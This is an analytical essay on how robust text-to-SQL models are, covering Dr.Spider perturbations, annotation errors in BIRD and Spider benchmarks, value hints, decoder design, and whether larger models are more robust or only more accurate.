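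Faults that the edit introduces are more serious. If 5% of the edited questions no longer match their gold queries, a perfectly robust model falls from 80% to 76%, a relative robustness of 95%. On Others, PICARD lost about 88 of 2,244 correct answers, or 3.9%. If the reviewers missed a similar share of paraphrases that changed the meaning, those faulty items alone could explain the loss. They could not explain the 51% drop on DBcontent-equivalence unless about half of that set were faulty.

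Newer benchmarks have more faults than Spider. BIRD uses larger databases with messier contents, and Spider 2.0-Snow, from a successor to Spider, has much longer queries. *Text-to-SQL Benchmarks are Broken* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, CIDR database conference, January 2026) found faults in 52.8% of 498 BIRD examples and 66.1% of 121 Spider 2.0-Snow examples. The group's fuller study, *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026), reports the same figure for BIRD but 62.8% for Spider 2.0-Snow, perhaps because it used a newer version of that benchmark's data.

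These rates count any example with at least one problem. In one faulty example, the annotators treated "grades 1 through 12" as K-12, which also includes kindergarten. In about 30% of the faulty BIRD examples, the question was ambiguous or didn't specify the form of the answer. Neither sample was random. BIRD's makers had picked the 498 examples as a smaller official test set, and the 121 were the only Spider 2.0-Snow examples with public gold queries.

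To find out whether the faults matter, Jin and colleagues drew 100 random examples from BIRD's development set, corrected the 48 that needed it and rescored 16 systems. Relative changes in score ranged from −7% to +31%, and some systems moved nine places in the ranking. CHESS, which prompts GPT-4o, rose from 62% to 81%, and the fine-tuned CodeS-15B fell from 56% to 52%. The small sample is unlikely to explain the new order, because the ranking on the uncorrected 100 had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full set (1 means identical) but only 0.32 with the ranking on the corrected 100.

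### Learning the annotators' mistakes

Two of the answers that CodeS-15B lost are relevant to overfitting. The annotators had left out `DISTINCT`, the keyword that stops a query from counting the same item twice. CodeS-15B had also left it out, and the original benchmark had marked its answers correct.

A fine-tuned model could learn such a habit from its training labels, and the habit would then raise its score on test labels from the same annotators. This would be overfitting in the full sense, and ordinary test scores would not reveal it. But the shared mistake doesn't prove that this happened, because the habit can have other sources. OpenSearch-SQL, which uses GPT-4o to write its queries, made the same omission in four examples.

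Kang, in the slides for *Text-to-SQL Benchmarks Are Broken*, reports a more direct test in which the group trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 164 BIRD examples, once with the original labels, of which 53.3% had incorrect SQL, and once with corrected ones. The model trained on the original labels scored about 5% lower on 91 test examples. That is a difference of at most about five answers, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. In one of its wrong answers, this model omitted `DISTINCT`, as the annotators had in a similar training example. The omission is more interesting than the score difference because it shows how incorrect labels could teach a model to make errors.

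A perturbed test does not always expose a learned mistake. If a program edits a gold query that wrongly omits `DISTINCT`, the new gold query omits it too. A model that has learned the omission passes both the original and perturbed tests and counts as robust, while a model that writes the correct query can fail both.

### "At most" and "at least"

Dr.Spider itself may have a fault. The phrase lists in its appendix pair "at most" with `>=` and "at least" with `<=`. If the program that made the Comparison set used the lists as printed, some of the edited questions in that set would mean the opposite of their gold queries.

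Like the worked examples, Spider's own data matches the phrases to the correct operators. In a copy of the data on Hugging Face, a question about states where "at least 3 heads were born" has the condition `count(*) >= 3`. A model fine-tuned on Spider would therefore tend to write the correct query, which would be marked wrong against a swapped gold query. PICARD scored 68.0% on Comparison both before and after the edit, with 13 answers becoming wrong and 13 becoming right. A swap could explain at most the 13 that became wrong, which amount to less than half a point on the average over all 17 sets.

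That limits the possible damage but doesn't prove that the lists are only misprinted. Checking the released questions and gold queries would settle it. Until someone does, the Comparison set is a poor basis for claims about how well a model handles inequalities.

### Right result, wrong query

A wrong query can also count as correct under execution accuracy if it happens to return the right result, as when `horsepower > 100` returned the same result as `cylinders > 4` in the car table. Testing on several databases does not rule this out.

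*SPOTIT* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed test database with a search for one on which the two queries disagree. The program treats every cell of a small table as an unknown, expresses each query's result as logical formulas, and adds the requirement that the results differ. A solver then looks for cell values that satisfy all the formulas. The two car queries, for example, return different results on a table with a single car that has 4 cylinders and a horsepower of 150, because only one query counts it. If the solver shows that no such values exist, the queries are equivalent on all tables up to the chosen size. They could still differ on larger tables, and no method can decide equivalence for every pair of SQL queries.

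Klopfenstein and colleagues applied this check to ten systems on BIRD. The systems' accuracy fell by 11.3% to 14.2% compared with the official scoring, and their ranking changed.

It would be natural to read the lower scores as the true ones, but often the gold query was at fault. One question asks for the birth date of the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein, where `-` and `+-` are the normal values. The gold query has this condition:

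```sql
WHERE T2.rnp != '-' OR '+-'
```

The database treats the text `'+-'` on its own as false, so the condition excludes only the patients marked `-`. All ten systems wrote queries that differ from this one. On the official test database, the gold query returns the same date as the correct query printed beside it in the paper, so the ordinary check accepts the correct answer by luck, while the stricter check rejects it. A benchmark with better equivalence checking therefore depends more on its gold queries.

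A lucky match can distort the result of a perturbed test in either direction. If a wrong query matches by chance before the edit but not after it, the pair counts as a lost answer, although the first query was already wrong. A lucky match after the edit can hide a failure. For example, DB-number changes "horsepower more than 150" to "horsepower more than 145", and in the four-row car table both conditions select the same car. A model that ignored the new number would pass. In a larger table the results will differ more often, but Chang and colleagues describe no rule that removes pairs whose answer stays the same. Some of PICARD's 98.3% relative robustness on DB-number may come from such pairs.

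Even the rule for when two results match is not standard. *Text-to-SQL Evaluation Toolkit* (Hassanzadeh, Perlitz and colleagues, 2026) points out that implementations of execution accuracy differ in how they treat extra columns, row order and empty results. Two empty results match trivially, so one version of the toolkit's metric counts only non-empty results. Another version also accepts missing or extra columns, because a request for "a list of customers" could reasonably return names, IDs or both. The toolkit also lets a question have several gold queries and gives credit for matching any of them.

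Extra columns matter for Dr.Spider because paraphrases such as "Which tournament has more than 10 games?" no longer specify which column to return. A system that returned each tournament's name and number of games would answer that question well, but it would fail a strict comparison with a gold query that returns only the name.

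## Which changes defeat models fine-tuned on Spider, and why?

Chang and colleagues (2023) found that models fine-tuned on Spider lost the most accuracy when the database changed, less when the wording of the question changed, and very little when its meaning changed. The table gives the average execution accuracy of four models before and after each kind of change.

| Test sets | RAT-SQL | SmBoP | T5-3B | PICARD |
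|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database (3) | 70.8% → 33.9% | 74.7% → 50.0% | 69.5% → 42.9% | 78.9% → 55.0% |
| Question (9) | 70.2% → 50.7% | 76.6% → 58.1% | 68.2% → 54.9% | 76.0% → 65.0% |
| Query (5) | 68.8% → 62.4% | 74.7% → 72.2% | 70.9% → 69.5% | 76.3% → 74.0% |
| All 17 | 69.9% → 51.2% | 75.7% → 60.8% | 69.2% → 57.1% | 76.6% → 65.9% |

RAT-SQL and SmBoP pair a pre-trained encoder, which processes the question and schema, with a decoder designed for SQL. T5-3B is a general-purpose language model with 3 billion parameters that writes the query as text. PICARD gives T5-3B hints in the input, which are database values that match words in the question. It also adds a checker, designed by Scholak, Schucher and Bahdanau in *PICARD*, that rejects any next piece of output that would make the query invalid.

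The scores are old, but database changes still cause the largest drop and query changes the smallest. The best version of *VCoT-SQL*, from November 2026, falls from 87.0% to 73.5% on the database sets, from 87.3% to 76.6% on the question sets and from 86.6% to 84.2% on the query sets. Its relative drop is about half of PICARD's for database changes (16% compared with 30%), but only slightly smaller for question changes (12.3% compared with 14.5%). VCoT-SQL was trained on BIRD as well as Spider, so its results don't isolate the effect of training on Spider.

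Edits that change the query's meaning lower accuracy the least because an edit such as "more than" to "at least" leaves the column names in the question unchanged. Most of the other edits break the match between the question's words and the database.

### "Youngest" without an age column

PICARD did worst on DBcontent-equivalence, which replaces a column with others that hold the same information. Its accuracy fell from 88.7% to 43.7%. After the same change, T5-3B scored 36.4% and RAT-SQL 12.0%.

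Chang and colleagues print four of PICARD's queries from this set. It had answered all four questions correctly before the change.

| The question asks for | Column before | Column after | PICARD's query after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| names and release years of the youngest singer's songs | `age` | `birthyear` | `ORDER BY age LIMIT 1` (wrong) |
| type and weight of the youngest pet | `pet_age` | `pet_birthyear` | `ORDER BY pet_birthyear DESC LIMIT 1` (right) |
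| number of dogs raised by female students | `pettype` | `is_dog` | `is_dog = 'D'` (wrong) |
| names of singers in 2014 concerts | `name` | `first_name`, `last_name` | returns both columns (right) |

In the first query, PICARD sorted by a column that the edit had removed. It used the column name that usually goes with "youngest", although the new schema had `birthyear` instead. It did not connect "youngest" with the latest year of birth, the kind of common-sense reasoning that Chang and colleagues think this set requires.

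But PICARD got that step right for the pets, including the reversed sort order, so a lack of common sense can't be the whole explanation. Shared words may also have mattered. The question about pets shares "pet" with `pet_birthyear`. The question about singers shares only "year" with `birthyear`, and there "year" refers to when the songs were released, so it is a poor clue to the singer's age. In the last query, "name" is part of both new column names. Four examples are far too few to confirm this guess.

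The error with the dogs probably has another cause. PICARD found the right column but not the right value. Before the change, "dog" matched a value stored in `pettype`, so the input included that value as a hint. Afterwards the column held only true or false, which match no word in the question, so the input gave no hint of how the database writes "yes". A person who saw only the column names would have to guess too. I would attribute this error to missing information rather than overfitting. VCoT-SQL's input lists two example values for every column, which may be one reason it loses less on the database sets.

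*Exploring Schema Generalizability of Text-to-SQL* (2023) reports a similar weakness. Leading models did much worse on test items generated by altering a database's structure and the gold query together. The paper calls existing datasets "too templated" to study the problem.

Results for later models depend heavily on the input they receive. *CodeS* (2024) introduced a family of open models with extra training on SQL. The 7-billion-parameter version, fine-tuned on Spider, scored 46.9% on DBcontent-equivalence after the perturbation, little better than PICARD. The same base model scored 62.0% in *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), again after ordinary fine-tuning on Spider.

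A likely reason for the gap is the separate classifier that, in both set-ups, first picks the tables and columns that look relevant to the question. If it discards `birthyear`, the model that writes the query has no good way to recover. The 2025 experiments used a classifier about ten times as large, chosen because it misses fewer relevant columns. The two set-ups also differed in how they selected the final query, so the classifier may not account for all 15 points. Still, a low score on this set can result from the classifier's mistakes rather than those of the model that writes the SQL.

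### Columns and values that the question no longer names

The nine question sets separate the possible causes better, because one of them is a control. Here are PICARD's results, from the most to the least stable:

| Change to the question | Before | After | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword-carrier | 85.0% | 82.7% | 96.2% |
| Others (plain rewording) | 79.6% | 78.3% | 96.1% |
| Keyword-synonym | 72.6% | 66.3% | 88.0% |
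| Column-attribute | 58.8% | 56.3% | 82.9% |
| Column-value | 82.9% | 69.4% | 81.7% |
| Column-synonym | 71.0% | 57.2% | 77.7% |
| Column-carrier | 86.9% | 64.9% | 73.0% |
| Multitype | 74.4% | 57.1% | 72.8% |
| Value-synonym | 72.5% | 53.0% | 69.2% |

PICARD loses only 1.3 points when questions are simply reworded, so unfamiliar sentences alone can't explain losses of 14 to 22 points elsewhere. New phrases for SQL keywords also cause limited losses. The large losses occur when the words for a column or a value change, or when several things change at once. RAT-SQL made the same kind of error on Spider-Syn, producing queries with roughly the right structure but the wrong columns.

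The other models lost accuracy even on the control, which only rewords the questions. RAT-SQL fell from 74.5% to 67.2% and T5-3B from 71.4% to 66.0%, so part of their loss on the other sets is probably a general sensitivity to wording. PICARD's exact set match also fell on the control, from 75.5% to 70.5%, apparently because its queries differed in form from the annotators' more often, mostly without changing the result. *SPENCE* (2026) reports that newer prompted models can also fail on Spider paraphrases that keep every schema word.

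Value-synonym was the hardest question set for PICARD and an even harder one for RAT-SQL, which kept only a quarter of its correct answers. Take the question about conductors whose nationality is not "US", in a database that stores "USA". A query with this condition runs without an error:

```sql
WHERE nationality != 'US'
```

It returns every conductor with a recorded nationality, Americans included, because no row contains the text "US".

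Wrong spellings are only some of the errors. PICARD's exact set match, which ignores values, also fell, from 70.4% to 58.3%. Without the matched value as a clue to the right column, the model more often got some other part of the query wrong.

The column-carrier perturbation removes the name of the column to be returned, for example by replacing a request for a name with "Who" or "Which tournament". Chang and colleagues write that PICARD is more vulnerable when such phrases, or values, imply a column than when a synonym replaces its name. Their figures support this for phrases but not for values, since PICARD kept 81.7% of its answers when a value implied the column and 77.7% when a synonym replaced its name.

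Some of the drop in accuracy on Column-carrier may be an unfair measure of the models, since its questions no longer specify which column to return. But Chang and colleagues also show an error that this ambiguity can't explain.

### One question, three wrong queries

The question is about the 3 youngest winners in a database of women's tennis matches. PICARD answers the original correctly but makes a different error after each of three small edits.

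The first edit renames the column `winner_name` to `champ_name`. PICARD then returns the wrong column, and its query also no longer selects the three youngest winners, even though the sorting depends on `winner_age`, which the edit didn't change. A broken link can evidently disturb parts of the query that don't use the renamed column, so counting only wrong columns would underestimate the effect of renaming.

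The second edit rewords the question with "Who", and PICARD then returns `winner_age` instead of `winner_name`, even though "who" asks for a name. The edit removes the word "name", which had identified the right column, and the word "winner" can't distinguish the two columns because it is in both of their names.

The third edit changes the number of winners from 3 to 8, and PICARD then searches for winners aged 8. The number belongs in `LIMIT 8`, just as the 3 belonged in `LIMIT 3`. This failure differs from the other two because the edit leaves every column name in the question unchanged.

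These examples show how an answer can go wrong, but not how often each error occurs. Chang and colleagues don't publish a count of PICARD's errors by type.

### Showing the model matching values

If broken string matches cause the failures, giving a model more matches should change the pattern of failures. Chang and colleagues could test this because they had two versions of T5-3B, one with PICARD's value hints and one without, and neither had the checker.

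The hints come from searching the database for text that resembles words in the question. For a question about singers from France, the input would list the column `country` with the value "France". This gives the model both the column that the condition needs and the database's spelling of the value.

The share of correct answers that each version kept, measured by execution, was as follows:

| Test set | T5-3B | T5-3B with value hints |
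|---|---|---|
| Column-value | 68.7% | 78.1% |
| Value-synonym | 52.5% | 63.7% |
| Column-carrier | 74.5% | 71.9% |
| Column-attribute | 89.1% | 83.1% |

(The paper's running text gives 35.8 and 46.1 for Value-synonym, which are close to the two models' accuracies after the change.)

The first two gains are expected. When the question contains only "Timmothy Ward", a match with the stored names identifies the columns to search. On Value-synonym, an approximate match can supply the spelling the query needs.

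The structure of the queries improved less. By exact set match, the version with hints kept 66.2% of its answers on Value-synonym, compared with 67.2% for the version without hints. Chang and colleagues conclude that the model overfits the string-matching feature. It learns to treat a match as a sign of the right column, so it does badly when rewording prevents the match.

The idea is plausible, but a one-point difference is weak evidence for it. The two percentages also cover different sets of questions, because the version with hints had more right answers to begin with. That version did better overall on the reworded questions, getting the structure right for 47.0% of them, compared with 43.7% for the plain version.

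Column-carrier is better evidence that the hints do some harm. The model got the structure of 461 of the 579 original questions right with hints and 426 without them. After the rewording, it still got 301 of those 461 right with hints, compared with 308 of the 426 without them. The gain therefore did not survive the rewording, and the hints seem to have replaced some of the model's ability to infer a column from the sentence. It is hard to say why, because this edit removes a column's name and leaves the values alone.

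The hints might also explain the error about the tennis player aged 8. Plain T5-3B lost no correct answers when such numbers changed, while the version with hints lost 6 of 101 and PICARD, which also has hints, lost 8. The hints treat words in the question as possible database values, which could make a model more likely to treat a row count as one too. With so few answers, this is a guess.

Results from later systems suggest that poor value matching limited accuracy and that developers could improve it. CodeS-7B, which uses its own search for matching values, scored 72.7% on Value-synonym after the change, nearly 20 points above PICARD, but its gain on DBcontent-equivalence was only about 3 points. A better search can match "US" to "USA", but there may be no similar text when the answer has moved to a column of birth years.

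### Starting with the parts or with the whole

The other design experiment compared two ways of building a query. A decoder can treat a query as a tree, with the command at the top and the table names, column names and values as leaves. For the earlier question about cars, the leaves are `cars_data`, `cylinders` and `4`.

A top-down decoder might first decide that the query counts rows that meet a condition, then that the condition is a comparison, and only then which column to compare. The decoder in *SmBoP* (Rubin and Berant, 2020) works from the bottom up. It starts with likely leaves, such as `cylinders` and `4`, and combines them into `cylinders > 4`. It then builds this into an expression that selects the matching rows of `cars_data`, and then into one that counts them. At each step it keeps a fixed number of the best pieces. Rubin and Berant argue that these pieces are meaningful small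 programs, while a top-down decoder's unfinished tree has little meaning by itself.

Chang and colleagues compared SmBoP with GraPPa, which has the same encoder but a top-down decoder. GraPPa doesn't predict values, so they had to use exact set match. SmBoP kept more of its correct answers under database changes, and GraPPa kept more under rewording:

| Test sets | GraPPa (top-down) | SmBoP (bottom-up) |
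|---|---|---|
| Database, average of 3 | 49.7% | 61.8% |
| Schema-synonym | 70.3% | 71.0% |
| Schema-abbreviation | 73.4% | 76.2% |
| DBcontent-equivalence | 5.5% | 38.1% |
| Question, average of 9 | 76.5% | 73.8% |
| Value-synonym | 79.0% | 57.8% |
| Others (plain rewording) | 85.2% | 86.8% |

They attribute the first result to decoding order. A decoder that begins with the leaves learns a better alignment between the question and the database, which helps when a column changes. One that begins with the structure depends less on the exact wording of the question, which helps with paraphrases. They suggest that a model combining both might be more robust.

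The results on individual sets fit this explanation poorly. Better alignment should help with renamed columns, but SmBoP leads by only 0.7 and 2.8 points there. Almost all of its advantage comes from DBcontent-equivalence, where GraPPa kept 18 of its 327 correct answers. RAT-SQL, which also decodes top-down, kept 20 of 310. Such a near-total failure could have a technical cause, such as a form of query that these decoders can hardly produce. Chang and colleagues removed queries that needed unseen grammar, which makes such a cause less likely but doesn't rule it out.

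The advantage of top-down decoding is even more doubtful. GraPPa does slightly worse than SmBoP on plain rewording, where it should do better if top-down decoding protected against paraphrases in general. Its lead comes mainly from Value-synonym, which is easier for it than for SmBoP because it never has to produce the value. Without that set, GraPPa's average over the question sets is 76.2% and SmBoP's 75.8%. The experiment shows that two models with the same encoder and training data can fail in different places, but it gives little reason to choose one decoding order over the other.

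### Overfitting without memorised answers

The clearest evidence of overfitting comes from the simplest edits. When the column `country` becomes `nation`, the question and the form of the query stay the same, and most people would hardly notice the difference. PICARD still lost 23% of its accuracy on Schema-synonym and 19% on Column-synonym, compared with 2% on plain rewording and 3% on the query sets. The model handled reworded questions and questions with new meanings well, as long as their words still matched the column names.

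PICARD had learned to look for the column whose name or contents appear in the question, a method that works on new databases. Memorised training answers would not produce this pattern, because queries copied from the training set would mostly have failed on the original questions too, and PICARD answered 79.3% of those correctly. Gan and colleagues had suspected in 2021 that success on new databases "heavily relies on the exact lexical matching" between question and schema. The method is sound for questions written by people who were looking at the tables, and Spider has thousands of those. A model that relies on it too much has overfitted to the way Spider's annotators wrote, even if it has not memorised any particular question.

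Alternatively, T5-3B may have been bad at synonyms and abbreviations for reasons unrelated to its training on Spider. The abbreviations, at least, are not hard in themselves, since they lowered PICARD's score by 10.2 points but lowered the score of Codex, which was not fine-tuned on Spider, by only 1.6. *EGREFINE* (2026) reports losses of 1.9 to 4.2 points for three newer prompted systems. But those systems use different and often larger models, with more exposure to real code, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of Spider. A cleaner test would fine-tune two copies of the same model, one on Spider as it is and one on the same questions with the column names paraphrased, and then test both with renamed columns.

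## Are larger models more robust or only more accurate?

Chang and colleagues tested three sizes of T5 on Dr.Spider after the same fine-tuning on Spider. T5-base has about 220 million parameters, T5-large 770 million and T5-3B 3 billion. The larger models answered more questions correctly before perturbation, and still answered a larger share of those questions correctly afterwards.

| | T5-base | T5-large | T5-3B |
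|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all 17 sets | 54.3% → 40.6% | 64.2% → 52.4% | 69.2% → 57.1% |
| Relative robustness, all 17 sets | 66.9% | 76.4% | 78.5% |
| Database sets (3) | 38.2% | 54.0% | 59.6% |
| Question sets (9) | 67.1% | 74.8% | 76.0% |
| Query sets (5) | 83.8% | 92.7% | 94.5% |

Increasing model size helps most with database changes. Most of the overall gain comes between T5-base and T5-large, where relative robustness rises by 9.5 points. It rises by only 2.1 points from T5-large to T5-3B, although each step makes the model three and a half to four times as large.

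The second step is also uneven. Relative robustness rises from 59.4% to 72.0% with abbreviated column names, but stays at 44% on DBcontent-equivalence, where a column of ages might become one of birth years. Most of the small gain on the question sets comes from Column-attribute, the smallest of them. T5-large kept 46 of 57 correct answers there, and T5-3B kept 57 of 64. Without that set, the average rises only from 74.0% to 74.3%.

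Chang and colleagues conclude that a larger pre-trained model is one way to improve robustness. But the three models lose similar amounts of accuracy (13.7, 11.8 and 12.1 percentage points), including on the database sets (28.3, 27.3 and 26.6 points). The larger models keep a higher share of their original accuracy largely because they start with higher scores. To tell robustness from accuracy, we need to know what score to expect after the perturbation from a model with a given starting score.

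### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) had this problem with image classifiers, in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. Classifiers that did better on the standard test images usually did better on new kinds of images too, so a high score on the new images was not in itself a sign of robustness. They plotted the two scores of many ordinary models against each other, fitted a line, and measured how far above or below it a given model lay:

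effective robustness = accuracy after the change − accuracy expected from the score before it

A model on the line has zero effective robustness, however accurate it is. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found that accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on unfamiliar data are closely related across many image datasets and types of model. *Exploring the Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) extended this work to language with over 350 models. In many cases, the first accuracy was enough to predict the second, and taking other differences between models into account didn't improve the prediction.

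The same calculation is possible for Dr.Spider. The best straight line through the three T5 models is:

expected accuracy after = 1.119 × accuracy before − 20.0

All three lie within 0.6 points of the line. That proves little, since a line nearly always fits three points closely when they rise together. The four systems below are a better test because the fit did not include them.

| System | Before | Expected after | Actual after | Effective robustness |
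|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-3B with value hints | 71.3% | 59.8% | 59.9% | +0.1 |
| PICARD | 76.6% | 65.7% | 65.9% | +0.2 |
| SmBoP | 75.7% | 64.7% | 60.8% | −3.9 |
| RAT-SQL | 69.9% | 58.2% | 51.2% | −7.0 |

The two systems built on T5-3B fall almost exactly on the line. So within the T5 family, a larger model, value hints and PICARD's checker all seem to raise accuracy after the perturbations by about as much as expected from the higher accuracy before them. By this measure, the larger T5 models are more accurate but not more robust.

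Researchers normally use far more than three models for such a baseline. They also usually fit the line to log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), because accuracy can't go above 100%. A log-odds fit here puts PICARD 1.0 point below the line and RAT-SQL 7.2 points below it, so the choice of scale makes little difference for systems whose starting scores are this close to the T5 models' scores.

### Two models with the same starting score

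RAT-SQL and T5-3B can be compared directly because their accuracy is almost the same before the perturbations, at 69.9% and 69.2%. After the perturbations, T5-3B is 5.9 points ahead.

In *Towards Generalizable and Robust Text-to-SQL Parsing*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2022) found a similar difference on Spider-Syn, which replaces schema words in the questions with synonyms. By exact set match, RAT-SQL with BERT lost 21.5 points and T5-3B lost 12.2. Even T5-large, which scored 2.9 points below RAT-SQL on Spider, scored 4.9 points above it on Spider-Syn. Gao and colleagues take this as a sign that models designed specially for Spider tend to overfit it.

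Overfitting is a reasonable explanation, but the two models differ in other ways. BERT is much smaller than T5-3B and was trained on far less text, so it may recognize fewer synonyms. RAT-SQL is also bad at predicting values. By exact set match, which ignores values, its deficit on Dr.Spider after the perturbations is only 2.9 points, about half as large. But values can't explain the Spider-Syn result, because Gao and colleagues' figures also exclude them.

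Gao and colleagues also tested a training method of their own, TKK, which first teaches T5 to write separate parts of a query and then the whole query. They report that it makes T5 more robust, because it scores higher than ordinary fine-tuning on Spider-Syn at every size. But it also starts higher:

| Exact set match, Spider → Spider-Syn | Ordinary fine-tuning | TKK |
|---|---|---|
| T5-base | 56.8% → 40.8% | 61.5% → 44.2% |
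| T5-large | 66.8% → 53.1% | 70.6% → 55.1% |
| T5-3B | 71.6% → 59.4% | 74.2% → 63.0% |

At the two smaller sizes, TKK loses more points than ordinary fine-tuning (17.3 against 16.0, and 15.5 against 13.7). It makes those models more accurate, but that is poor evidence that it makes them more robust.

The table also has a comparison that favours size. T5-large with TKK and T5-3B without it score only one point apart on Spider, but T5-3B is 4.3 points ahead when the questions use synonyms. Execution accuracy gives much the same result. The gain from a larger pre-trained model held up better against synonyms than the gain from a better way of training on Spider. This is only one pair of models, but it fits Gao and colleagues' suspicion that some gains on Spider are specific to Spider.

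### Newer models in several sizes

Later model families show the same flattening. The CodeS models (2024), with 1, 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters, scored 66.3%, 72.8%, 75.0% and 75.1% on Dr.Spider's changed examples after fine-tuning on Spider. *SQL-R1* (2025) trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open code model, with the same method, based on reinforcement learning. Those models scored 66.4% (3 billion parameters), 76.7% (7 billion) and 78.5% (14 billion) on Spider-Syn. Neither set of results includes scores for the same examples before they were changed, so the results don't show whether the larger models are more robust or only more accurate.

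The CodeS paper suggests that its largest model may have overfitted, because it scored 84.9% on Spider's development set while the 7-billion-parameter model scored 85.4%, a difference of about five questions. If the larger model relied more on patterns specific to Spider, it should also have fallen further behind the smaller one on Dr.Spider, but it did not.

On DBcontent-equivalence, the smallest CodeS model scored highest, at 53.9%, while the other three scored between 46.9% and 47.9%. All four models used the same classifier to select relevant columns. The classifier must have kept enough information to answer at least 53.9% of the questions, so wrongly discarded columns can't be the only reason for the larger models' low scores.

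*SPFT-SQL* (2025) has the most useful recent comparison because it gives the execution accuracy of several sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on both Spider and Spider-Syn. Model sizes are in billions of parameters ("B").

| Qwen2.5-Coder | Spider | Spider-Syn | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 13.7 |
| 14B | 83.8% | 74.3% | 9.5 |
| 32B | 79.6% | 73.7% | 5.9 |
| 14B, fine-tuned | 84.8% | 68.4% | 16.4 |
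| 32B, fine-tuned | 85.2% | 77.2% | 8.0 |

The 7B and 14B models are level on Spider, but the 14B model is 4.5 points ahead on Spider-Syn. The two fine-tuned models are also nearly level on Spider, and the larger one is 8.8 points ahead on Spider-Syn. If these results are taken at face value, the larger models are more robust than their accuracy would predict, a pattern the T5 models did not show on Dr.Spider.

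Another possible explanation is that scores around 84% on Spider are close to the highest a good model can get without copying the annotators' habits, because many of the benchmark's items are faulty or ambiguous. Two models of different ability could then tie on the original questions and differ only on harder ones. On BIRD, a harder benchmark, the 14B model scores 58.0% and the 7B model 51.5%, which suggests that they differ in ability and that a ceiling on Spider is part of the explanation. The fine-tuned pair differ by only 2.7 points on BIRD, so a ceiling is a less convincing explanation for their 8.8-point gap on Spider-Syn.

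The drop in accuracy also depends on the set-up. *VCoT-SQL* also tested the 7B model with a filter that removes irrelevant parts of the schema, and it lost 11.0 points on Spider-Syn instead of 13.7. That 2.7-point difference is more than half of the 14B model's apparent advantage.

### A 7-billion-parameter system in 2026

The best version of VCoT-SQL uses a model with 7 billion parameters, a little over twice the size of T5-3B. Its accuracy falls from 87.1% to 78.3% on Dr.Spider, a relative drop of 10.1%, compared with 14.0% for PICARD. Most of the improvement is on database changes, where its relative drop is about half of PICARD's.

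How one extends the T5 baseline determines whether new systems look more robust to database changes than their gain in accuracy would predict. VCoT-SQL scores 87.0% on the database sets before the change, far above T5-3B's 69.5%. A straight line through the T5 models' database scores predicts 61.9% after the change, so VCoT-SQL's 73.5% would be an effective robustness of almost 12 points. A line through the log-odds of the same scores predicts 73.8%, which would make its effective robustness about zero. Three models from 2019 aren't enough to determine which line is right, and a proper baseline would need ordinary models that score 80% or more before the change.

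The system's other versions show how much robustness can vary among models of about the same size. One uses DeepSeek-Coder (6.7 billion parameters) and another uses Qwen2.5-Coder (7 billion). Both had the same kind of training, filter and correction step.

| Base model | Database sets | Question sets | Query sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder | 86.2% → 69.6% | 85.8% → 74.2% | 84.3% → 82.3% |
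| Qwen2.5-Coder | 85.0% → 72.5% | 84.8% → 74.9% | 85.7% → 81.7% |

The DeepSeek version starts 1.2 points ahead on the database sets and ends 2.9 points behind. Size can't explain the reversal, so how the two base models were built or pre-trained must matter.

### What else changes when models get larger

Comparisons between model families usually mix size with pre-training data. *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization* suggests how much the data can matter for accuracy. After ordinary fine-tuning on BIRD, a general DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters scored 51.8%, and a DeepSeek model for code with 6.7 billion scored 60.6%. Doubling the size of the general Qwen2.5 model from 7 to 14 billion parameters raised its score less, from 58.8% to 64.3%.

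Exposure to code may help with some perturbations and not others. Chang and colleagues think Codex copes well with abbreviated column names because it saw many of them in public code. But Codex did worse than the much smaller T5-3B on two other perturbations. On Column-carrier, where a word like "who" implies the column, Codex kept 60.9% of its answers and T5-3B kept 74.5%. On Column-attribute, Codex kept 64.6% and T5-3B kept 89.1%. They suggest that Codex learned from the short descriptions programmers write for their code, which don't sound much like spoken questions. They call this analysis subjective because the details of Codex's training are not public.

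*EvoSchema* (2026) found that closed models were more robust than fine-tuned open models when tables were split or merged, and similarly guesses that the closed models had seen a wider range of material in pre-training. But open models trained on altered schemas were more robust than the GPT models in the same tests, so a model can also become more robust without being larger or more widely trained.

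The steps added around a model can help as much as using a larger one. On BIRD, *VCoT-SQL* raised one 7-billion-parameter model from 53.9% to 66.5%. The schema filter alone added 5.0 points, and the special training and correction step added 7.4 without the filter. The filter could be what helped with database changes on Dr.Spider, since it is meant to find the right columns, but nobody has tested these parts separately on that benchmark.

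These aids also tend to help small models more, which can hide the effect of size. *Cheaper, Better, Faster, Stronger* (2025) showed models the same schema in several formats and combined their answers, which raised accuracy by 12 points for Qwen3-8B and 7.3 for Qwen3-32B. *ReToolSQL* (2026) gave two Gemma 4 models tools and the same reinforcement learning. The smaller model gained 3.3 points and the 31-billion-parameter model gained 2.0. Neither result is for a perturbed benchmark, but they mean that a gap between two sizes in a bare prompt could shrink a good deal in a full system.

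Contamination is harder to rule out for recent models than for T5. A model that had seen Spider's development set could score higher on the original questions and so appear less robust when they are perturbed. Dr.Spider has been public since 2023, so a newer model could also have seen the perturbed questions, which would make it appear more robust. Larger models generally memorise more of their training data, so either effect could be mistaken for an effect of size.

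Sometimes size makes almost no difference because the model lacks information. BIRD supplies expert hints with its questions, and some of the hints contain parts of the gold query. Nan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DIVER*, tested CodeS models that had trained with these hints, and then took away the leaked answers:

| CodeS model | With hints | Without leaked answers | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
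| 1B | 50.5% | 34.8% | 15.7 |
| 3B | 55.0% | 40.4% | 14.7 |
| 7B | 57.2% | 41.7% | 15.5 |

The largest model lost nearly as many points as the smallest. Nan and colleagues argue that even a much larger model could not close this gap, because it would still lack information about the database's contents. For instance, a model has to look in the database to find that a school type is stored as "SSS".

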